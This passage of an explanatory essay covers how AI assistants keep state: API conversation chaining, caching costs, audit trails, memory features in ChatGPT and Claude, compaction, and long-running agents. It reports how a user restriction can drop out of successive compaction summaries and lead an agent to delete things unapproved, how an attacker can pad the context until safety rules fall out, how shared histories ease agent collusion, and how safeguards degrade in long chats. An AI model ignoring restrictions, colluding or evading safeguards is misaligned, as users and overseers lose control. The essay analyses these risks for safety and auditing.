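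The software engineer Sean Goedecke is more suspicious. In *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API is to help them hide*, he argues that the interface exists mainly to keep reasoning traces from developers. OpenAI admits to the competitive motive, so the dispute is about how much it matters. Encrypted items count against one version of his argument, since they let OpenAI hide reasoning without storing the conversation. Either way, the developer has to resend or refer to text that influences the model and that nobody outside OpenAI can read.

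### What resending costs

Long conversations become expensive because each call includes the whole history again. Take a conversation of 20 turns in which every turn adds 500 tokens to the input. The first call has 500 input tokens, the second has 1,000, and call number k has 500 × k. The total is

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 500 × 210 = 105,000 input tokens,

although the transcript is only 10,000 tokens long at the end. For n turns of equal length, the total is (n + 1)/2 times the length of the final transcript. A conversation of 40 turns would need 410,000 input tokens, about four times as many as one of 20.

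Chaining saves the application the work of storing and sending the transcript, but it does not reduce the total tokens billed, because OpenAI still charges for the earlier ones.

Prompt caching, which OpenAI introduced in October 2024, lowers the price of the repeated part. If a request begins with the same text as a recent one, OpenAI can reuse the keys and values it computed earlier. For GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, OpenAI charges $2 per million ordinary input tokens, $0.10 per million cached tokens and $2.50 per million tokens written to the cache. Without caching, the 105,000 tokens in the example cost 21 cents. If every call finds the earlier text in the cache, the 10,000 new tokens cost 2.5 cents and the 95,000 repeated ones cost about 1 cent, for a total of about 3.5 cents, or about a sixth of the original price.

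This can make trimming the history cost more than sending all of it. Suppose the application sends only the five most recent turns, which cuts the total to 45,000 tokens. From the sixth call on, the input starts with different text each time, so the cache doesn't help. The bill comes to about 8 cents, more than twice the cost of sending everything with a working cache. A long block of fixed instructions at the start would narrow the gap, because OpenAI could still cache that part.

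The saving depends on the cache lasting until the next call. Since May 2026, OpenAI has by default kept cached text for up to 24 hours for organisations without Zero Data Retention. In October 2026 it added an option that keeps text in the cache for 12 hours, at 2.5 times the ordinary input price for each token written. In the example, this would double the cost of writing to the cache from 2.5 to 5 cents, which is worthwhile if the user often returns after several hours.

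With caching, OpenAI may also keep the encrypted keys and values from the computation on its machines for up to 24 hours. On GPT-5.6 and later models, developers can set a minimum cache lifetime, but this doesn't tell them when OpenAI will delete the data.

### Where a conversation ends

In all three methods, the model receives text, computes a reply and keeps nothing. The method affects how long earlier turns remain available to include in that text. If the application resends the transcript, the conversation ends when the application discards the transcript. A chain ends when no one continues it, and by default OpenAI does not promise to keep the stored responses for more than 30 days. A conversation object does not expire by default.

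Suppose a shop creates one conversation object per customer. A customer complains about a broken kettle in March and asks for a discount on a toaster in September. The September input includes the complaint, although the two requests are separate tasks. If the shop created a new object for each request, nothing would carry over by this route. Both designs use the same model and endpoint, and differ only in the line of code that decides when to create a new object.

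The context window is not a reliable substitute for an end date. GPT-5.5's million-token window would take 200 days to fill at 500 tokens a turn and ten turns a day. Compaction, which replaces old turns with a summary, can extend the conversation further.

Two agents can also work from the same conversation object, which gives them the kind of shared history that Drexler argues makes collusion easier. Agents on separate forks of a chain start with the same history but do not see each other's later turns.

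### What an auditor can reconstruct

Suppose an assistant approved a payment on the twelfth turn of a conversation, and an outside auditor wants to know what input the model had at that point.

If the application resent the transcript and logged each request, the auditor can read exactly what it sent, including any trimming. But the developer controls this evidence, and can invent the model's earlier lines or change the log later. If storage was on, the auditor can compare the log with OpenAI's copies for as long as OpenAI keeps them. If storage was off, the auditor has no independent copy, apart from any monitoring logs that OpenAI holds for its own purposes.

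A chain gives better evidence for a shorter time. Each stored response records the model, the instructions, the tools, the token count and the previous response's identifier. An auditor with access to the customer's account can start from the payment and follow the identifiers back to the first message, but this recovers only one branch. If the developer ran the twelfth turn three times and kept the answer that approved the payment, the auditor would need to find the other two attempts in the account's logs. The forum contributor complained at launch that the API had no way to list stored responses.

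A conversation object is the easiest to read. It holds the messages, tool calls and tool outputs together, and they may still be there a year later. Coffey and Mital present this kind of detailed record as useful for auditing. But the object shows only its current contents, which may differ from its contents at the twelfth turn. If developers can delete and insert items, someone could remove the message that led to the payment or add a request for approval that the customer never made. A turn with storage off may be missing. OpenAI promises to keep a conversation's items beyond 30 days, but makes no such promise for the rest of each response, including the instructions and the model name. An auditor who needs these for an old conversation may have to rely on the application's logs.

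Token counts provide a partial check. In the example of 20 equal turns, the twelfth call should have 6,000 input tokens. If the saved response shows 5,500 but the auditor's reconstruction has 6,000, the model probably didn't receive one of the turns. If the saved response shows 6,500, something has since disappeared from the record. The count doesn't identify the missing text, and legitimate trimming or compaction would produce the same mismatch.

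The auditor can't read the reasoning under any of the three methods. An encrypted item shows that the model generated some reasoning before it approved the payment, but not what that reasoning was. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs automated checks for signs of misalignment during agent work in supported requests, and these checks can stop a conversation for review. The auditor has to ask OpenAI what a check found.

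## Adding memory that lasts between conversations

A conversation object keeps the turns of one conversation, so a customer who opens a new conversation starts without them. Memory adds saved information to the new conversation's input without changing the model's weights.

### Four operations

Every memory feature performs four operations:

1. Write: the product saves a piece of information outside the context window, usually as text.
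2. Consolidate: it goes back over the saved text, merging duplicates and updating or removing old entries.
3. Retrieve: when a new request arrives, it selects the saved text that might matter.
4. Insert: it adds that text to the model's input.

The simplest memory is a text file that a developer writes and consolidates by hand and pastes in full into every request. This works until the file outgrows the context window or most of it is irrelevant to most requests. Larger products automate the decisions about what to write, consolidate and retrieve, and they differ mainly in what makes each decision and when.

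Each operation can fail. Writing can miss a fact or record one that the user never stated. Consolidation can introduce an error into an entry that was correct when saved. Retrieval can leave out the entry that mattered, and the model may ignore an inserted entry or give it too much weight. The user sees only the final answer and can rarely tell from it which operation failed.

### ChatGPT, from a list of notes to a summary

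OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in April 2024. Its June 2026 post, *Dreaming*, traces the feature's history since then. At first, users could ask ChatGPT to remember something for future chats, and the model wrote these "saved memories" only during a conversation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the mechanism from chat records that users donated. The model could call an internal tool named bio to store a short sentence about the user, or to update or delete entries.

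OpenAI now compares this version of ChatGPT's memory to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The entries also became outdated because ChatGPT had no regular process for revising them.

In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well as the user's saved memories. OpenAI calls the method "dreaming" because a background process writes memories from the chat history without any request from the user. Saved memories stayed until the user deleted them, but ChatGPT could change the details it remembered from past chats. OpenAI therefore advised people to use saved memories for anything they always wanted ChatGPT to remember.

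The system that OpenAI began to release in June 2026 relies on dreaming instead of the saved list. *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* (The Decoder, 2026) describes the result as a prose profile, sorted into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. The release began with paying users in the United States. OpenAI planned to include free users within weeks, having cut the computing needed to serve them to about a fifth of the previous amount.

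Some users preferred the list. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one of them says the old entries had been a way to configure ChatGPT. A list keeps a rule in the user's words, whereas a background process may reword or drop it. Where OpenAI offers the choice, users can switch back to the list.

According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve the response, rather than searching a user's whole history for every answer. Depending on the user's plan and region, the context can come from past chats, saved memories, standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. If Gmail is connected, an email from a stranger can therefore supply some of this context. ChatGPT may also add remembered details to a web search, such as the user's diet when they look for a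 restaurant.

### OpenAI's scores for the three versions

OpenAI tested the 2024, 2025 and 2026 versions of memory for paying users on three abilities. The first is recall, which requires the model to correctly use a fact that the user mentioned earlier. In a typical prompt, a diver asks which equipment would work with "my underwater photography setup" without naming the camera. The second is following preferences, such as suggesting vegetarian meals when a vegetarian asks for ideas. The third is answering questions whose correct answer depends on how much time has passed.

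The table combines the figures from The Decoder and from Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Neither outlet gives a 2024 score for staying current.

| Test | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first dreaming system | 2026: new dreaming system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
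| Staying current | not given | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The gains are large, but the newest version still fails about one in six recall prompts and one in four time-dependent prompts. OpenAI wrote and ran the tests itself and gives little detail about the prompts. If OpenAI also used newer models for the newer versions, part of the gain comes from those models.

The tests also don't measure how often ChatGPT brings up a remembered fact where it doesn't belong, because their prompts need one. A system that saves more has more opportunities to make this mistake.

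### Claude, with files that the model edits

Anthropic offers developers a memory that they store themselves. Its *Memory tool* guide describes a folder of files that Claude can view, create, edit, rename and delete. Claude reaches the files only through the developer's application, which carries out the commands Claude outputs and includes the results in the next call's input.

When a developer turns on the tool, Anthropic adds an instruction to the input. The instruction tells Claude to check the memory folder before doing anything else and to record its progress there, because its context window might be reset at any moment.

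In Anthropic's example, a user asks for help with a customer-service ticket. Claude first asks to list the folder, and the application returns the names and sizes of two files, one of customer-service guidelines and one of refund policies. Claude then opens the guidelines, which include a rule to address customers by their first name, and only then asks the user for the ticket's details. The user has waited for three calls, and each call's input included the outputs of the earlier ones. But the refund policies take up no space in the context window unless Claude opens them.

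In this design, the model decides what to write and chooses which files to read by their names, so a badly named file may go unread. To change a fact, Claude supplies the old text and its replacement, such as "Favorite color: blue" and "Favorite color: green". If the old text appears more than once, the application should return an error and leave the file unchanged. After a successful edit, the old value is lost unless the application keeps a history.

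Anthropic says that Claude will usually refuse to write down sensitive information, but it suggests that developers add a stricter filter of their own.

Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the harness as well as the model, has a fuller version of the same idea. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that each session starts with a fresh context by default, and whatever the agent built up is lost when the session ends. To carry information over, a developer creates a memory store, a collection of text documents, and attaches it at the start of a session. The agent sees the store as a folder and works with it using its ordinary file tools.

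A session can have up to eight stores, each with up to 10,000 memories. The developer can make a store read-only, and the file system then rejects any writes to it. An accounting firm might attach one read-only store of reporting standards to every session and a separate writable store for each client. If it gave every session the same writable store instead, a note from one client's work could turn up in another's. In *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic presents agents' ability to share what they have learned with each other as a benefit.

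Agents add entries as they work, so a store gradually fills with duplicates, contradictions and outdated facts. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a procedure for cleaning it up. The company announced the procedure on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*. A developer starts a job with one store and 1 to 100 past sessions. Claude merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new conclusions drawn from the transcripts. It writes the result to a separate store and leaves the original unchanged, so the developer can compare the two and decide whether to keep the new one.

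Anthropic and OpenAI both call the process dreaming, but they give customers different amounts of control. Anthropic's version runs when a developer starts it, and its changes take effect only when the developer switches to the new memory store. ChatGPT's version runs in the background, and users can correct the result only afterwards.

### Gemini and moving memories between assistants

Dash and colleagues list ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini as assistants that keep information from past conversations. Google also lets users import memories from other assistants.

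Such imports are possible because a memory is ordinary text. A ChatGPT user can ask the chatbot what it remembers about them, and any other model could use the reply. With Managed Agents, a developer can export the memory files and load them elsewhere. A user who changes assistants may therefore not have to start from nothing, and the company that receives the text may learn about years of conversations on a competitor's product.

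If only the summary moves, the chats behind it stay with the old provider. Suppose ChatGPT has wrongly concluded that a user is diabetic because they once asked for recipes for a diabetic friend. In ChatGPT, the user might find that chat and see how the mistake arose, but the new assistant has only the claim, without the chat it came from.

### One trip to Singapore

OpenAI uses the example of a trip to Singapore to explain what changed between versions of ChatGPT's memory. The same example can be followed through the four operations.

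In spring, a user asks ChatGPT to remember that they are travelling to Singapore in July, and the model writes an entry. The entry is correct, but "July" has no year unless the model adds one. When the user later asks for help with the itinerary, ChatGPT retrieves the trip and other details from earlier travel planning, which in OpenAI's example are an interest in wildlife photography, a need for strong air conditioning and a liking for quiet dinners. With these in its input, the model plans a day around a bird park and a night safari instead of a standard tour of the waterfront, Chinatown and a beach.

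In August the user is back home and asks for takeaway food available that evening. If the memory entry hasn't changed, the model may assume the user is still in Singapore. In OpenAI's example of a stale memory, the model works out that it is 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends places there that stay open all night.

Dreaming deals with this by rewriting the entry. "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and the model suggests restaurants near the user's home in California. OpenAI's examples don't follow one real trip, since the answer about California is dated 30 May.

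The rewrite is based on the date, which doesn't show that the user went. If the user's employer cancelled the trip and the user never told ChatGPT, the new entry is false, and it sounds more certain than the old one. If the user later asks ChatGPT to suggest a city they haven't visited, it might leave out Singapore. An entry such as "planned to visit Singapore in July 2026" would avoid this error.

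Merging can cause other mistakes. Suppose the user also used the model to help a sister plan a holiday in Singapore with her two small children. A summary based on both chats could wrongly say that the user has two small children. It could also record a requirement for one trip as a permanent trait. In OpenAI's example, the model describes the user's need for air conditioning as "unusually strict", which would be wrong about someone who had asked for it once during a heatwave.

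A Claude memory file would still list the trip as upcoming until the model edited the file or the developer ran a dream. Anthropic's rule of replacing contradicted entries with the latest value works well if the user moves the trip from July to September. It could fail if the user misspeaks or is talking about a different trip to the same city.

### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

Outsiders can rarely see what a memory feature has written about its users. Dash and colleagues got access to such records through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, which gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, each with at least 100 conversations, who obtained their records and donated them. Of the participants, 27 lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe,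 and 58 were men. The researchers searched the records for the bio tool and found 2,050 memory entries from 1,058 conversations, belonging to 65 of the 80 participants.

84 entries, or 4%, followed a request to remember something, and 25 participants had made such a request. The model wrote the other 96% without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". All the phrases they list are English, but 30 of the 65 participants mainly used another language, so 4% may be too low. Even if the share were several times higher, the model would still have written most of the entries without being asked.

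OpenAI's rules allow this, since they let ChatGPT save useful details without a request. But it doesn't match OpenAI's description of saved memories as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember. The Decoder reports that the original feature saved only what users explicitly asked it to, which wasn't true for these participants.

The researchers found that 28% of the entries included personal data as the GDPR defines it, such as names or details of a person's economic or social identity. They also found that 7% included data that the law specially protects. Most of this protected data concerned health, and 35% of participants had health information in their stored memories.

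OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information on its own initiative. However, about 140 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were sensitive, and the researchers found requests for 84 entries. Even if all 84 were sensitive, the researchers found no request for roughly 60 other sensitive entries.

These shares are estimates. GPT-4o labelled the entries, and in a sample of 100 it agreed with two human annotators 74% of the time on average. The annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

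The researchers also classed 52% of entries as psychological, meaning they refer to the user's state of mind. Some are intimate, such as one recording that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another that a user relied on ChatGPT's advice partly because they couldn't afford other help. But 73% of the psychological entries contained a "desire", which includes any preference or goal, such as wanting to improve one's Spanish, so the 52% figure probably includes many harmless notes.

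Most entries were based on what users had written. GPT-4o compared the entries with each user's history and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The last two groups total about 185 entries, an average of nearly three for each user with memories.

Some of those low ratings are unfair to ChatGPT, because GPT-4o didn't have access to the files that people had uploaded. Others reflect real mistakes. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved the claim that the user likes Nirvana. Another asked it to change someone's occupation to something more interesting, apparently for a piece of fiction, and it saved the invented career in fashion in the same memory as facts about the user.

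Dash and colleagues summarise their results by saying that 84% of memories are directly grounded in the user's context. But they measure grounding by how many of an entry's words also appear in the user's history, and an entry can reuse a user's words and still get the meaning wrong.

The overlap is 70% within a single conversation and rises to 84% when the researchers add memories from past conversations. They suggest that older memories may influence newer ones, in which case a wrong entry can lead to others.

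The study covers only the bio tool, so its percentages may not apply to the dreaming system, which draws on far more of a user's chats. To give some idea of what a wider search would collect, one experiment had open models imitate ChatGPT's memory writing on all of the participants' messages. ChatGPT itself had saved something from only about one in eleven. The share of entries with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%, and the new entries contained much that the originals did not.

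They also tested a tool that rewrites a message before the user sends it. It turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting, which leaves less about the user to save. Users can decide what to reveal before the system saves anything, but the model loses context that might have improved its advice.

### Who decides and who can look

In the designs from OpenAI and Anthropic, the person whom a memory describes seldom decides what goes into it:

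| Memory | What selects the text to save | What can revise it | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories | The model during a chat, sometimes at the user's request | The model in a later chat, or the user | The user, as a list |
| ChatGPT dreaming | A background process | The same process, with corrections from the user | The user, through a summary |
| Claude memory tool | The model | The model, or the developer | The developer |
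| Claude memory stores | The model, or the developer | The model, the developer, or a dream | The developer |

The summary that ChatGPT users see isn't complete. OpenAI says it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources it doesn't display individually. ChatGPT can also list sources under an answer, such as an earlier chat or an email, but the list may not include everything that shaped the answer. If a user selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT should mention it less often, but the original chat or email remains.

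Earlier chats can still have some effect after memory is switched off. OpenAI allows limited use of context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations, and this is separate from personalisation. A reviewer who needs proof that nothing carries over therefore can't rely on the memory setting alone.

Claude's file-based memory is easier to inspect. Anthropic records the agent's reads and writes as ordinary tool calls, so an auditor can see which file the agent opened before it answered. In Managed Agents, each change also creates a new version linked to the session that made it. These records help developers much more than their customers, who can see only what the developer chooses to show them. A patient who uses a clinic's assistant may not know that a file about them exists.

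### Does the model itself change?

Companies often describe memory as learning. OpenAI writes that it helps ChatGPT learn a user's preferences, and Anthropic writes that agents can learn from every session. One of Anthropic's customers calls this "continuous learning" and credits it with fewer errors on repeated work. In each case the product has saved text. If the developer deletes that text and every other record of the earlier work, the same model goes back to answering as it did before.

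If a provider instead updated weights that all its users share, one person's data could influence answers to other users. Nobody could list what the model had learned or delete a single fact, as they can with a file. A provider could in principle keep a separate set of weights for each user, but it would still have no readable record of what the weights contained.

The guides that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their memory features explain how the products save text and supply it to a model. None of them mentions weights that change as a person uses the product. This is good evidence about how these features work, but a provider could still have changed a deployed model's weights through live use by late 2026, separately from any feature it calls memory.

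User data can still reach the weights, though more slowly. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models if a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on, which users can turn off. By default, it doesn't train on content from its business and education products. Drexler's car fleet also learns through new versions. The same conversation can therefore leave a note that affects one user's next chat and contribute slightly to a model that everybody uses.

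### What a new conversation starts with

Two people who type the same question into a new chat give the model much the same input, unless it has memory, which can make their inputs very different. In an example from OpenAI, a diver asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure underwater. Without memory, the model returns a general shopping list and leaves the diver to check that the parts fit together. With memory, it already has the names of the diver's camera, underwater housing and two models of flash, and it recommends a particular trigger.

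Persistent memory makes testing harder because new accounts lack the material that long-standing users bring to every chat. To find out how an assistant behaves for those users, testers need to use accounts with realistic histories and compare the answers with a no-memory baseline, in which the same model gets the same input without its memory.

With persistent memory, a new conversation also no longer reliably marks the start of a new episode. OpenAI offers temporary chats, which can exclude existing memories, but the user has to choose one before the conversation starts. In Managed Agents, a session starts blank unless the developer attaches a memory store.

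Suppose the shop with the kettle complaint creates a new conversation object for each request, but also gives its assistant a memory store for each customer. The input for the toaster request can then include a note about the kettle. The note may be a line long and may leave out how the shop settled the complaint. Unlike the old transcript, it is the model's own account of what happened.

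## Running one task for hours or days

A saved note can be used in a conversation months later, but each call ends when the model finishes its reply. An agent that works on one problem all night therefore makes many calls, and the harness has to link them. The harness decides how much of the earlier work to include in each call and whether to make another.

### The loop

When the agent that fixes one bug a day starts work, the harness sends the model its standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the bug report. The model can't run anything itself, so it outputs a tool call, a piece of text that names a tool and its settings, such as a request to run the program's tests. The harness runs the tests, one of which fails, appends the tool call and its result to the transcript, and sends the whole transcript in a second call. The model now has the failed test in its input and outputs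 a request to open the file where the error occurred. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

The sample code in *Compaction*, an OpenAI guide for developers, runs a loop for as long as a variable in the developer's program is true. The same model can be used for a session of ten steps or ten thousand. But if the harness stops only when the model makes no more tool calls, the model's output largely determines how long the session lasts.

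The transcript grows with every step. If it starts at 20,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the transcript fills a 200,000-token window after 90 steps and a million-token window after 490. Problems can start before the window is full, because models lose focus as the history gets longer, according to Anthropic's guide *Compaction*.

### Compaction

Compaction replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary that the model writes. In Anthropic's version, the developer can set the threshold, which is 150,000 input tokens by default and can't be lower than 50,000. When a request exceeds the threshold, the service has the model summarise the conversation, puts the summary in a marked block and continues the reply from there. The application adds the block to its transcript like any other output, and in later calls the service drops everything before the block.

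Anthropic's default prompt for the summary states that the summary will replace the raw history and should help the model continue the task. It instructs the model to "Write down anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings". A good summary should therefore include anything the user has prohibited, but the prompt doesn't mention prohibitions. An older prompt in Anthropic's developer kit, now deprecated, listed user preferences and promises to the user among the things to preserve.

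Developers can supply their own prompt, which replaces the default entirely. Anthropic's example prompt tells the model to focus on code snippets, variable names and technical decisions. A developer who copied it for an email assistant would lose the default's general request for anything helpful and have no instruction about the user's wishes.

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends a second method, compaction on demand, in which the application decides when to request the summary. The application can keep the last few turns word for word and let the agent continue working while the model writes the summary. It can also compact at a natural break, such as the end of a subtask, instead of halfway through deleting a list of files.

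OpenAI's compaction returns an encrypted item that carries the earlier state and reasoning forward in fewer tokens. The developer passes this item on unchanged and can't read it. Anthropic returns its summary as text, so a developer can search it for a restriction and, by setting the service to pause after compaction, add the restriction again before the agent continues. A developer using OpenAI's item can't check whether a restriction was kept, so they have to resend any they depend on.

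### Clearing old tool results

Tool results, such as web pages, file contents and test logs, can take up much of an agent's transcript. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a way to remove them by rule before the input reaches the model. By default, the 2025 version cleared results, oldest first, once the input reached 100,000 tokens. It kept the three most recent tool uses and replaced each removed result with a placeholder. The tool calls stayed, so the input showed that the model had opened a file, but not what the file contained. Anthropic has since added an option that clears the model's reasoning from earlier turns.

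Clearing can't introduce a false statement, as a summary can, because the model writes nothing. Unlike a summary, which gives no sign of what it left out, the placeholder shows the model that something is missing, and the model can run the tool again.

Clearing removes the oldest tool results first, but these may be the most important. If an agent reads a project's rules from a file at the start, the rules enter the transcript as a tool result and are among the first to be cleared. Developers can exempt a tool from clearing, which protects the rules if the agent reads them with a dedicated tool.

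Like trimming the history, clearing breaks the cache from the first removed result onwards. Anthropic lets developers set a minimum number of tokens to clear each time, so the service breaks the cache only when doing so frees enough space.

### Progress notes

Progress notes are files, so they can outlast a session, whereas a compaction summary belongs to one session's transcript. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* lists tracking a project across sessions as a use of the memory tool, which lets Claude edit files that the developer stores.

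Suppose an agent spends three nights moving a company's records to a new database. At the end of the first night, it writes in its notes that it has converted 40 of 120 tables, that the invoices table failed because of its date format, and that the customer table needs the manager's approval. The harness starts the second night with an empty transcript, so the agent reads the notes and continues with the next table.

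If the notes contain an error, the second session has no transcript to check them against. For example, the agent may have written that 40 tables were finished when it had tested only 30. A harness can catch this by running the tests at the start of each session and adding the results to the input. But the harness can't recover the reason for leaving the customer table alone, which now exists only in the notes and the manager's memory.

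All three sessions belong to one task, so these notes become carry-over only if the file is still there for the next job.

### Scheduled runs

A model can't start itself because it doesn't run between calls. For an agent to check a mailbox every half hour, a timer outside the model has to start the harness, which sends the model its instructions and any notes from earlier runs. Only the timer stays active between runs. These 48 separate runs a day can look to the user like one agent that is always on.

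There is little evidence about how common such runs are. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) grouped nearly a million tool calls from the company's API by type. One group was automated monitoring of a system's health during "heartbeat checks", a name that suggests a timer started them. Claude scored this group 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk.

The timer is itself persistent state. If a user sets one up for a product launch and forgets it, the agent will keep checking for news of the launch long afterwards. Capping each run at 1,000 steps doesn't prevent this, and a half-hourly schedule would still allow 48,000 steps a day.

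### An illustrative session of 1,000 steps

This example uses invented figures to show how losses add up. A session starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and task description, and each step adds 2,000. At 160,000 tokens, the harness compacts the transcript to the original 20,000 tokens plus a 10,000-token summary.

The first compaction comes after 70 steps (140,000 ÷ 2,000). The session then continues from 30,000 tokens, so each later compaction comes 65 steps after the previous one (130,000 ÷ 2,000). The fifteenth and last compaction in 1,000 steps comes after step 980.

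Without compaction, the transcript would have reached about 2 million tokens, and the 1,000 calls would have had about 1 billion input tokens in total. With compaction, the calls have about 93 million, plus about 2.4 million for writing the summaries.

Now suppose the user sends an instruction as an ordinary message in the first few steps, so that it isn't part of the original 20,000 tokens, and each compaction keeps it with probability 0.98. The chance that it survives all fifteen is

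0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74.

In about one session in four, the agent finishes without an instruction that any single compaction would almost certainly have kept. Longer sessions make this worse:

| Steps | Compactions | Instruction survives if each keeps it 98% of the time | If each keeps it 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 74% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 76 | 22% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 153 | 5% | 86% |

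The calculation assumes that compactions are independent, which is unlikely to be exactly true. An instruction that appears under a clear heading in the first summary will probably also appear in the second, so the risk of losing it falls over time. But an instruction can also survive in a weaker form. "Don't delete anything until I approve it" might become "user wants to review deletions", and then "review deletions" in a later summary.

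If the user had put the instruction in the original 20,000 tokens, the harness would have sent it word for word in every call. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, recommend doing this on purpose and call it "pinning". They also warn that an attacker can fill the window with harmless conversation until the safety rules drop out, which pinning should prevent.

### What Anthropic measured and what a developer can

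In 2025 Anthropic tested the memory tool and context editing, which removes old material from the model's context, on an internal set of search tasks that took many steps. Context editing alone improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and the two together improved it by 39%. If both percentages are relative to the same baseline, most of the gain came from context editing, and adding memory improved on context editing alone by about 8% (1.39 ÷ 1.29 ≈ 1.08).

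In a separate test with 100 turns of web search, context editing reduced token use by 84% and let the agent finish tasks on which it would otherwise have run out of context. The cost would probably have fallen by less than 84%, because cached tokens are cheap and clearing context invalidates the cache.

Anthropic does not report the number of tasks or the scores behind the percentages, and the tests covered search with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. Search suits context editing unusually well, because the agent can discard a page once it has found the answer or ruled the page out. A coding agent, however, may need a file it opened three hours earlier. The tests measured task performance, so an agent that ignored a restriction but finished its search could still have scored well.

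To test how compaction affects an agent on their own tasks, a developer can run the same task with a high and a low compaction threshold and compare how often the agent still follows a given restriction. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, publishes Inspect, a framework for running such tests. UK AISI's *Compaction* shows how to run an agent with automatic compaction, which by default starts at 90% of the context window.

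Estimating the loss from single compactions takes many runs. If a developer compacts 50 transcripts and finds the instruction in 49 of the summaries, the estimated survival rate is 98%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89.5% to 99.7%. The chance that the instruction survives fifteen compactions could then be from about 19% to about 95%. A better test is to run complete sessions and check at the end whether the agent asks before it deletes. This test doesn't assume that compactions are independent, and it also catches cases where the summary keeps the instruction but the agent ignores it. Only the full-session test works with OpenAI's encrypted items.

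### How long sessions last

The best public figures on running time come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In a study of autonomy, Anthropic measured how long each turn lasted, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then declined somewhat, which Anthropic attributes partly to its user base doubling between January and mid-February.

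A session can include several turns, since a user can answer a question and let Claude continue. Anthropic's internal sessions averaged 3.3 human interventions in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August. The data predate the longest-running models and exclude agents that other companies run through the API. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions, so it can't tell whether a customer's agent stopped after an hour or has been running for months.

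METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. People often mistake this for the model's running time. Anthropic cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which is now an older model. The model might finish a task of that length in twenty minutes, or take all day if the tests are slow. A reviewer who wants to know how long an agent can act without supervision needs the harness's logs, since a time horizon measures only the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete.

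Anthropic argues that people give models less freedom than they could handle, based partly on METR's figure, though it accepts that the two measures aren't directly comparable. The growth in long turns was smooth across model releases. A purely technical cause should have produced jumps, so users' habits seem to matter too. Experienced users let Claude work without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This kind of oversight requires someone to be watching, which is less likely when a task runs overnight or for days.

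### Safeguards in long conversations

A long session can weaken a limit on a model's behavior even if no text is missing. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long exchanges than in short ones, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly point a user who mentions suicide to a helpline at first, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. The model's weights don't change during the session, so the longer input is the likely cause.

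*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models' refusal rates shifted by 30–70% when the context exceeded 100,000 tokens. Refusal rates can rise or fall, and a model that starts refusing harmless requests has also become unreliable. A safety test with short prompts is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave at step 800 of a session.

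OpenAI has since reported improvements. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI ran these tests itself and gives no starting rates for the improvements, so the 50% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

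Part of the May update adds memory. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious concern arises. Someone who reveals an intention in one chat and asks a harmless-sounding question in another may get a more careful answer. In evaluations, more than 4,000 notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. OpenAI deliberately gave up some separation between conversations because a limit on each conversation can't detect a risk that develops over several.

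### A lost restriction and a deleted inbox

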